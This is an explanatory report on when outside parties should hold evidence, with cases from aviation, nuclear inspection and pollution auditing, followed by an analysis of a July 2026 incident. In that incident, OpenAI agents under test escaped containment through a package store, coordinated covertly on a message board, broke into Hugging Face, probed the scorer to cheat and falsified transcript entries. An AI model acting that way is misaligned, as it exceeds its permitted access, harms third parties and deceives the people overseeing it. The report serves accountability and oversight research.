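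The system cost about 2.6 million Canadian dollars a year, of which the industry paid about three quarters. According to Archipelago Marine Research (2011), a monitoring contractor, the audit cost boats about 3% of the value of their catch. Reviewing all the footage would have raised the cost by about 150%, and putting observers on every boat by about 300%. The audit is still in use. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *British Columbia commercial rockfish harvester fined $25,312 for multiple violations* (2025) lists logbooks, video, dockside checks and the audit as the ways the department tracks catches.

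### What zero misses in 100 checks can show

Suppose a checker picks 100 incidents at random from a complete outside record and finds all of them in the operator's log. The log may still be missing other incidents. If the operator fails to log 3% of its incidents, the chance that all 100 are in the log is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. If it fails to log 1%, the chance is more than a third.

If 100 checks find no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3% by the usual statistical standard, which rules out only rates that would produce no misses less than 5% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so the limit falls to about 1% after 300 checks with no misses and 0.3% after 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to checks on AI incidents, such as METR's tracing of 100 messages after the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, if the checker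 chose the items at random.

The upper limit is higher if some of the chosen records are unavailable. If the checker draws 100 records, finds 94 in order and cannot examine the other 6, the cautious approach is to count those 6 as misses, which raises the limit to about 12%. Replacing them with records that are easier to obtain would hide the problem. The calculation also fails if the operator picks the sample or knows in advance which records the checker will examine.

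A random sample of records is unlikely to reveal rare incidents. If a checker reads 100 random records and finds no unreported incident, up to 3% of all the records could still contain one. If each of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 had been in only one of the roughly 141,000 transcripts it searched, a random sample of 100 would have had only about a 1 in 470 chance of including any of them. A checker can work more efficiently by sampling heavily from records where incidents are likely, such as runs that set off an alarm, and allowing for the uneven sampling when calculating the total. Some of the sample still has to come from the other records, because the operator is most likely to have missed incidents that set off no alarm.

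## When an outside party should hold the evidence

Sampling an operator's records at random works only if the records still exist and nobody has altered them before the check. Both are more likely if an outside party holds the records or a copy. But outside custody costs money, exposes confidential material and can make people less willing to talk to investigators, so it isn't worthwhile for most records. Six conditions help to decide when it is.

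### The conditions

The most basic condition for outside custody is that only the operator controls the evidence. Symantec's wrongly issued certificates were in public logs, so Google could find them without Symantec's help. Custody of Symantec's own files would have added little to that search, although it might have helped test the claim that Symantec had destroyed the private keys.

How much the operator gains from under-reporting also matters. An operator with little to gain can still lose a log through carelessness, but a record-keeping rule will usually deal with that.

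Some evidence is easy to alter, or expires unless someone saves it. The logs that Microsoft used to date the 2023 intrusion normally lasted only 30 days. Other evidence is much more durable, such as the composition of a broken metal part.

Losing a record matters less if investigators can repeat the event. An engineer can retest a forklift's faulty sensor, but nobody can repeat the moment when a worker stepped in front of the forklift. Events involving software are harder to repeat than they look. Anthropic could rerun its models to find out why they had attacked real companies, but only because it still had the transcripts to restart them from.

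The case for outside custody is stronger when victims may not notice the harm. A pedestrian knows a car has hit her, but people living downstream of a dye factory may never learn what it put in the water. If they don't complain, nobody asks for the factory's records.

The last condition is that the harm is severe, because severity determines how much expense and intrusion an arrangement can justify.

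Counting how many of the conditions apply would be a mistake, because one missing condition can outweigh the others. If someone else already has a complete and reliable record, holding the operator's copy adds little, however severe the harm. If the harm is trivial, a live feed to a regulator is excessive even when every other condition applies.

### From a retention duty to seizure

Outside custody can range from lodging a short code with a regulator to having an investigator take the machine away. A retention duty, which leaves the evidence with the operator, is the mildest alternative. The table applies each arrangement to the warehouse company whose driverless forklift knocked over a worker.

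| Arrangement | In the warehouse | When it is justified | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention duty | The company must keep its forklift logs for a year, and longer after an accident | Only the operator has the record, and it expires | The company edits or deletes the log anyway |
| Lodged hash | The company sends the regulator a code for each day's log | The operator also gains from under-reporting and could alter the record | The company deletes the log or refuses to produce it |
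| Sealed copy | A custodian stores a copy and opens it only under agreed rules | The harm could also be serious, and nobody could re-run the event if the record disappeared | The company leaves something out before making the copy |
| Live feed | The regulator receives readings as the forklift makes them | Severe harm could also go unnoticed, so nobody would ask to open a sealed copy | The company moves or blocks a sensor, or nobody looks at the feed |
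| Seizure | An inspector takes the forklift and its computer | Someone has noticed severe harm, and the original evidence is at risk | Evidence disappears before the inspector arrives |

Operators will object to the cost of even a retention duty. Text logs are cheap to store, but video from dozens of cameras isn't, and keeping all of it forever would be wasteful. A sensible minimum retention period is the time outsiders usually take to learn that something went wrong. For example, logs kept for only 30 days can't help investigate an intrusion discovered 60 days after it happened.

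A hash commitment is the easiest way to address worries about trade secrets, because the code that the operator lodges does not reveal the file's contents, but the operator can still delete the file. A company that expects to lose its operating permit over a log may prefer to delete it and face suspicion about the missing file. If nobody can re-run the event, the loss is permanent, and only a copy held elsewhere protects against it.

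A copy held by an outside custodian gives hackers a second place to attack, which is a serious objection, particularly if one custodian stores copies for a whole industry. The company can reduce the danger by encrypting the copy before handing it over, so that anyone who breaks in gets only unreadable data. But the company must not have the only key, or it could refuse to unlock the file. One solution is to split the key between the company, the custodian and a court, so that any two of them can open the file together. The custodian and the court could then open it without the company, and a thief would have to steal two of the three parts.

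Personal data need separate rules, because encryption protects them only until someone opens the file. The custodian can agree in advance to show investigators only the relevant minutes of a recording and to delete the rest after a fixed period. A shorter period protects workers' privacy better but makes it more likely that the copy will be deleted before anyone notices the harm.

With a live feed, the operator has no time to edit a record before handing it over. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat send the pollution regulator continuous readings of the particles they emit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research network that runs randomised trials, describes a scheme in the city of Surat in which such factories cut their emissions by 20 to 30 percent. The trial tested a market in which one group of factories traded permits to pollute.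 Both groups came from factories that were already installing the monitors, so the cut isn't evidence that live feeds reduce pollution.

Seizure is the most disruptive arrangement because the operator loses its equipment and perhaps the chance to repair a dangerous fault. It makes sense after a death, or when switching on a machine could destroy evidence, as with the Autopilot computer in the Tesla case. It is too disruptive to use routinely after minor damage, such as a dented shelf.

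### Flight recorders

A fatal airline crash meets nearly all the conditions. The aircraft's recorders may hold the only full account of what happened on board, the airline may be liable, nobody can repeat the flight, and the harm is severe. But people notice a crash, so an investigator can take the evidence afterwards without having to monitor every flight.

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for air accident investigations (reprinted in a collection of legal texts by France's air accident investigation bureau, BEA, 2024). The country where the accident happened must keep the aircraft and its contents in safe custody, protected from theft, further damage and unauthorised access. It must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The investigator in charge has unrestricted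 control over the wreckage and the recorders, and the country must arrange for experts to read the recorders without delay.

Annex 13 lets advisers proposed by the airline help examine the wreckage and take part in reading the recorders, under supervision, but they may not reveal what they learn without permission. A reasonable objection to outside custody is that the operator's own engineers may understand the evidence best. This arrangement answers it by letting them contribute their knowledge without controlling the recorders.

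A US regulation, eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, covers the period before the investigator arrives. After an accident or incident that it must report, the airline must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and its maintenance and crew records as far as possible until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, the airline may move the wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public. If it moves anything, it must record the original position in photographs, sketches and notes where possible. It must also keep its internal documents and memos about the accident until the NTSB allows otherwise. Documents of this kind showed who at Cruise had known that its car dragged a pedestrian.

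These duties can't save a recording that the machine has already erased, which has happened even in aviation, the industry with the best-known custody rules. A cockpit voice recorder runs in a loop, and US rules required it to keep only the last two hours. If something goes wrong early in a long flight, it may overwrite the important part before the aircraft lands. According to Airways' *U.S. Mandates 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted more than a dozen accidents and incidents since 2003 in which investigators got the recorder too late. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum from 2 hours to 25 for newly built aircraft.

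A government that holds the evidence can also have a conflict of interest. In some recent accidents where investigators suspected a deliberate attack, governments ended the safety investigation early or transferred it to another body, and the final report came late or never. In March 2026 ICAO, the UN aviation agency that maintains Annex 13, approved changes in response. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest hand the investigation to another country or a regional body, or invite outside observers. The changes also make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay. They do not apply until November 2028, and the country with the conflict can still decide whether to hand over the investigation.

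Pilots have reason to dislike a microphone that records everything they say at work, so Annex 13 limits what investigators can do with the recording. Cockpit audio must never become public, and investigators may not disclose the names of the people involved. The final report can include transcript extracts only if they are relevant to the analysis. Investigators should keep only copies of records where possible, and must refer anyone who requests a record to its original source if there is one.

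The limits also exist because, according to a note in the Annex, people may stop speaking openly to investigators if others use the material for purposes unrelated to safety, and future investigations would suffer. An Annex 13 investigation therefore has the sole purpose of preventing accidents and must stay separate from any proceedings about blame. A designated authority can still release a protected record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to current and future investigations. The pilots' federation, IFALPA, wants no exceptions, and its *Use of Flight Recorders* holds that nobody should use onboard recordings except to investigate accidents or incidents.

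The fear that disclosure will make people less candid is better founded for some records than for others. Witnesses may say less next time, and pilots may talk less freely in the cockpit, but disclosure doesn't change what an altitude sensor records. The list of protected records in BEA's text of the Annex fits this distinction fairly well, covering cockpit sound and images, witness statements and medical details, but not the aircraft's raw readings of speed and altitude. Other industries could likewise restrict the use of interviews and private conversations while giving investigators and courts freer access to machine logs. Restricting what a custodian can release need not leave victims without evidence, as long as a court can still demand the original from the operator.

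### North Korea's plutonium

In nuclear inspection, the operator is often a government, the harm could be catastrophic, and the people at risk can't tell if a few kilograms of plutonium are missing. Inspectors therefore have to collect evidence before an incident happens. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visits nuclear sites, takes samples, and installs cameras and seals.

North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. On 4 May the government gave the agency its initial report, a list of its nuclear material, and inspections began that month. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, at a plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It presented the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process to the inspectors, who sampled both.

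The inspectors could now compare the plutonium and the waste with each other and with the fuel history North Korea had declared. Fuel that stays in a reactor longer produces plutonium with a larger share of heavier forms, so the plutonium's composition partly reveals how long the fuel was inside. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should also match.

According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992. The plutonium did not match the waste or the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and waste together were inconsistent with just one round of processing. North Korea had made the material, kept it for two years and handed it over itself, so its custody was no better than that of an operator's log. The evidence was still good because changing the composition of plutonium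 and waste to support a false account is much harder than rewriting a logbook.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the list. In January 1993 IAEA officials told North Korea that they could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". The difference matters because a bomb takes kilograms. A later IAEA fact sheet is slightly firmer, and states that the analysis suggested undeclared plutonium existed.

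To determine the amount, the agency wanted records of past operations and samples from two sites it believed held nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly visited one site in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. They later learned the building also had an underground level. North Korea refused further access because the sites were military and because the agency had used third-party information in asking to see them.

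Secrecy was a stronger objection here than it is for most companies, because armies have legitimate secrets. The IAEA replied that it had no interest in anything military and only wanted to know what the space under the floor was for. It also offered to discuss ways of protecting North Korea's security, provided inspectors could still do their work and take samples. This is a good model for disputes over trade secrets. The operator can cover, black out or remove anything irrelevant, but it can't declare the whole building off limits. The complaint about third-party information was weaker, because the agency's own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration.

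On 1 April 1993 the agency's board found that North Korea had breached its agreement by refusing access, and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. The board did not find that North Korea had built a bomb or diverted a particular amount.

The following year North Korea destroyed the best remaining chance of an answer. It claimed that its small reactor still held the original load of fuel. Measurements of selected fuel rods would have either confirmed this or shown that an earlier load had been removed. The IAEA had explained as early as February 1993 that it needed to select and secure certain rods when they came out, but in May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without letting it do so. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the result irreversible. Inspectors could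 still use the samples they had taken in 1992 after relations broke down, but they had never gained custody of the rods, and within weeks it was too late to select the ones they needed.

Camera surveillance at North Korea's Radiochemical Laboratory also stopped for certain periods between February 1993 and March 1994, and inspectors found broken seals. They filled part of the gap by taking new samples and measuring radiation at selected points in the plant. Preliminary results showed no sign that North Korea had processed recently used fuel in the meantime. Inspectors may still be able to work out what happened during a gap in a live feed if the activity left physical traces, but they can rarely do the same for missing digital records.

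The North Korean case changed what people expected of an inspection. The IAEA described its task there as verifying the correctness of the country's initial report and assessing its completeness. The different verbs make sense, because an inspector can confirm that a declared container of plutonium exists but can hardly prove that there are no others anywhere in the country. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, connects the case with the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Parts of that programme had been close to sites the IAEA was inspecting. Since the early 1990s the IAEA has therefore treated looking for undeclared material as part of its job, although some countries have challenged its authority to do so.

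### Gujarat's auditors, and who paid them

Many outside checkers depend on the operator for their next job, unlike IAEA inspectors, who do not depend on the country they inspect. In Gujarat, for example, the more polluting factories had been required since 1996 to hire private auditors, who measured the pollution three times a year and reported it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so the auditors depended on the factories for work. This was true even though each auditing firm needed certification, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report.

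An honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800, but factories reported paying an average of about $480. Auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different audit system, run with the regulator. The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new four-part system and left the other 240 under the old one.

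1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and typically within two weeks. The study calls these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's figures matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

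Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of factories under the old system, so the two groups could be compared. Auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings within the legal limits, but the engineers found only 56% within them. The gap was especially wide for airborne particles, where auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit and the engineers found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the readings were real.

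Advance notice is an innocent explanation for only part of the gap. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, whereas the engineers arrived unannounced. But this doesn't explain why auditors charged less than the measurements cost, or why so many readings clustered just under the limit. Factories under the new system also knew their audit dates, yet the gap there fell from 29 percentage points to about 5, a drop of roughly 80% in false reports of compliance.

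Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, which no longer chose or paid their own auditors. The improvement therefore can't have come only from recruiting more honest firms. This is the best evidence in the three cases that being outside the operator does not make a checker independent.

The trial can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of it. Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution jumped clearly when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but they had not randomised its timing. The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor who was paid centrally could still take a bribe if there were no backchecks, and one who faced backchecks but needed the factory's business would still gain from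 a reputation for leniency.

Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, average readings at factories under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's summary credits the reform with a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, without separating the two. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to act against if reports were accurate. It threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

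The reform did not solve the problem of missing reports, which honest auditing can't fix. In each of the two years, about 30% of factories under the new system filed no audit, much the same as under the old one. Some had closed or disputed that the rules covered them, but others chose to risk the penalty.

The trial also provides a rare estimate of the costs and benefits of independent checking. Duflo and colleagues put the costs at about $1,300 per factory, including the extra monitoring and some of the new pollution equipment, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the costs leave out what factories spent on running the equipment. They also warn that the results might fade over time if the engineers doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

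Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Factories now pay a fixed price, and software picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official at the regulator can influence the choice. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, India's national rules also assign auditors at random and exclude anyone with financial, family or past consulting ties to the project. But a regulator that copies random assignment without the backchecks should not expect the same results, because the trial tested them only together.

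## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: the accounts compared

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI held most of the records of the attack, but Hugging Face had some of its own and published the first account before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out how capable its models were, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. They could still install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for them. From 8 July they misused Artifactory to reach the internet and to leave each other messages. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging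 Face credentials in a public dataset. Agents then ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private data and code, until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

### Six weeks of accounts

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system and a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test. Three days later Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete.

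Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI added to its post on 28 and 29 July, then described the incident on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. On 26 August it published the technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Outside investigators who had worked inside OpenAI published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

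The two companies compared records and discovered that they were investigating the same incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents tampering with the company's own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this was when OpenAI realised the two investigations concerned the same incident.

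Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. These matches are much stronger evidence of who was responsible than Transluce had when it linked earlier probes to OpenAI.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

The agents launched the attack from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that belonged to neither company. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing firm, was renting it, and anyone on the internet could reach the application inside without logging in. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while stopping the attack.

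Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's summary of how investigators extracted the agents' commands from the sandbox logs and matched them to entries in Hugging Face's own logs. The agents had split and encrypted many of their commands to disguise them, and the investigators deciphered most of these with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). They had first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack code. The investigation produced a list of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

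Matching the two sets of logs made the reconstruction more trustworthy. The agents had full control of the sandbox and could have altered its logs, but they would also have had to alter Hugging Face's logs to hide an action completely. Decoding the logs was just as important. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT firm, a plain search found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that decoding revealed.

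The figure of 17,600 counts attempts, most of which failed, and it is a minimum because Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox logs. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. This suggests that they weren't trying to break anything, at least in the actions Hugging Face recovered.

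An outsider later confirmed part of Hugging Face's timeline. Kane, a researcher who normally evaluates language models, used an AI agent to search for traces of the attack and found a public archive that had automatically saved settings from datasets uploaded to Hugging Face. A dataset in the archive dated 11 July, the busiest day of the attack, contained three names that also appear in the timeline. The archive was hosted on Hugging Face's own platform, so it was not fully independent, but it had captured the material routinely. It is no longer online, and although removing attack code is sensible, others can no longer check the record there.

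The companies' accounts differ on some details, including when agents gained full control of the sandbox. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face found agents running commands with full control from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's technical report puts the first commands there at 08:30 and full control at 11:34. Both companies use UTC, so time zones can't explain the difference. Hugging Face's time is probably more accurate, because the company had logs from the machine itself and OpenAI's own chronology shows an agent posting complete instructions for breaking into the sandbox at 03:32.

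The other difference is over whether Hugging Face's source code was changed. Hugging Face's review reportedly found no unauthorised changes, but OpenAI reports that agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it. The proposed change never took effect and the modified branch no longer exists, so Hugging Face may have meant that no change survived.

### What changed between July and August

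| Claim | July accounts | Accounts of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | 16 July: an unknown model. 21 July: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. 28 July: OpenAI never intended to release the second model | About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many agents | No figure | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face |
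| Other services touched | 21 July: none mentioned. 27 July: a sandbox at an unnamed provider. 28 July: four accounts on four services | Modal was the provider. OpenAI calls the storage platform only "Organization 1" |
| Why they did it | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked, according to the outside investigators |
| What OpenAI had noticed | 21 July: its security team found the activity | Staff saw warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July |

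Hugging Face probably did not know how many agents were involved. Its summary of 27 July refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one. Hundreds of agents were working through the same outside machine, so the company had little chance of telling them apart. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' transcripts and could estimate the number at 700, relying on an AI model's judgment of which agents took part.

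As the companies learned more, they also reported more about other services. Modal contributed only a statement, quoted in OpenAI's technical report, that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The other reports are consistent with this. They say the agents took over a customer's sandbox but not Modal's own systems, so Modal's statement does not mean that its customers were unaffected. OpenAI's count of four accounts covers only the Hugging Face incident. In the same update, OpenAI said its models had accessed "a few" more during other tests.

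The explanation of the agents' motive changed most. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Hugging Face also concluded that the agents were trying to steal solutions, but made clear that it was inferring this, since it had seen their commands but not their reasoning.

According to Wijk and colleagues, many agents could already produce the right flag by cheating. They kept going to find out how the scorer worked, because they expected it to read their transcripts and reject an improperly obtained flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check. Many agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

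The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the order of the motives is less certain than the fact that agents had both. The labels also depend on what the agents wrote about themselves, the kind of evidence that Anthropic later admitted it had trusted too much.

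OpenAI's August documents differ in emphasis. The technical report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The blog post adds that many of the agents had the correct flag days earlier and kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report dates the first message on an improvised message board to 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw an agent using such a board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

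After Artifactory failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July failure did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. The two August documents differ slightly on how much the warnings mattered. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have".

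OpenAI's announcement of 21 July mentioned none of this, although people inside the company already knew some of it. In the first hours of 20 July, responders had disabled 311 parts of Artifactory that agents were using for messages, but the announcement did not say that the agents had communicated. OpenAI described the message boards publicly at Black Hat about two weeks later.

This gap has an innocent explanation. OpenAI had connected the two incidents only the day before, called its findings preliminary and promised more. That does not settle whether any law required it to report the missing facts. The public evidence shows that some staff knew about the warnings in May and June, but it does not show that the people who wrote the announcement knew. It therefore gives no basis for alleging concealment, though it does not rule it out.

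Some of OpenAI's July wording was true but misleading. Just after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert was about the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, and it came six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Most readers would conclude from the wording that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face.

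On 21 July, OpenAI described one model as "pre-release". It presumably knew then that it had no plans to release the model, so its update a week later corrected loose wording rather than reporting a new finding. In the same update, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. According to the later technical report, a third model took part in the activity against OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, but the final stages of its training were different. The July assurance still holds because it covered only the exploitation of Hugging Face, not everything the agents did that month.

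### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions in advance. The questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

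OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. To protect trade secrets, it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators state at the start of their report that, apart from the places they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

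They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask its staff for data. They also could not question the internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

The investigators' job did not include confirming OpenAI's own report, and they did not see it before publication. But OpenAI drew partly on their work when writing it, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the reports had been written independently.

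The investigators refused a fee, which removed one of the ties that had compromised Gujarat's pollution auditors, but they still needed OpenAI's cooperation. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This admission is unusual and useful, but readers can't tell which decisions they mean.

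The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

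### How more transcripts changed the findings

At the start of the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts. The investigators asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's staff had selected the transcripts, roughly 285 in all, by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete this set of transcripts was. They picked 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of them among the transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated that the true share was roughly 30%, allowing for matches the search had missed. Most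 of the evidence about the attack was therefore missing from the set, and the investigators listed this as a limitation in their draft.

They had already proposed a wider search on 3 August but offered to continue with what they had. OpenAI chose to continue, on the grounds that collecting everything would take too long. After the second draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, covering every ExploitGym run by either model between 7 and 13 July that contained the address of the message board. Some of these were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300.

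The new rule did not depend on anyone's idea of what an important step looked like, and it changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could trace messages from writer to reader, and they found coordinators assigning work to hundreds of other agents. Some agents had given up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others.

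The investigators also found that they had misread a term that appeared all over the board. They had taken it for a project stage, but it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main coordinators. Most importantly for anyone who relies on transcripts, they learned that agents had falsified some of them, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its report would have contained none of these findings.

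### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated their completeness test on the larger set. They drew another 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding shared files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the point where each message was written.

It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent responsible but not the action, usually because the transcript stopped too early or had lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment reset. It could not find an author for the last one. (The report's detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, which makes 101 in all. The slip is too small to affect the conclusions.)

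Agents in the set wrote 99 of the 100 test messages, so the investigators concluded that the set's agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. But the transcripts recorded the writing of only 93 of the messages, so the investigators put the share of activity they could see at a bit over 90%. A separate estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity is consistent with the gap.

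By the usual standard, one miss in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 5%, so the sample alone supports "over 95%" but not "well over". The share of activity recorded could be as low as about 87%.

The test could also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the message board, because the sample came from the board and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address. The investigators found agents exchanging information elsewhere, including through outside file-sharing services, but judged this to be a small minority of the relevant communication.

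### Transcripts the agents had falsified

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. These entries show a command or result that does not match what happened. The agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators, and they do not seem to have tried to falsify the reasoning itself. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases they already knew about.

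The investigators had no transcripts from 13 to 19 July, so they could not rule out more serious tampering after the period they examined. During that week, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems, including the machines that ran Artifactory. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, so the agents may have had a chance to edit or delete messages first. They might also have found a way to alter older transcripts.

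The investigators thought major changes to the board were unlikely. In the transcripts they had, agents had sometimes tried to delete messages but never succeeded, and had little reason to try. The investigators also expected that agents capable of erasing all trace of their tampering would have left some less successful attempts behind, but they found only small experiments. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and it is weaker for a week in which the agents had far greater powers.

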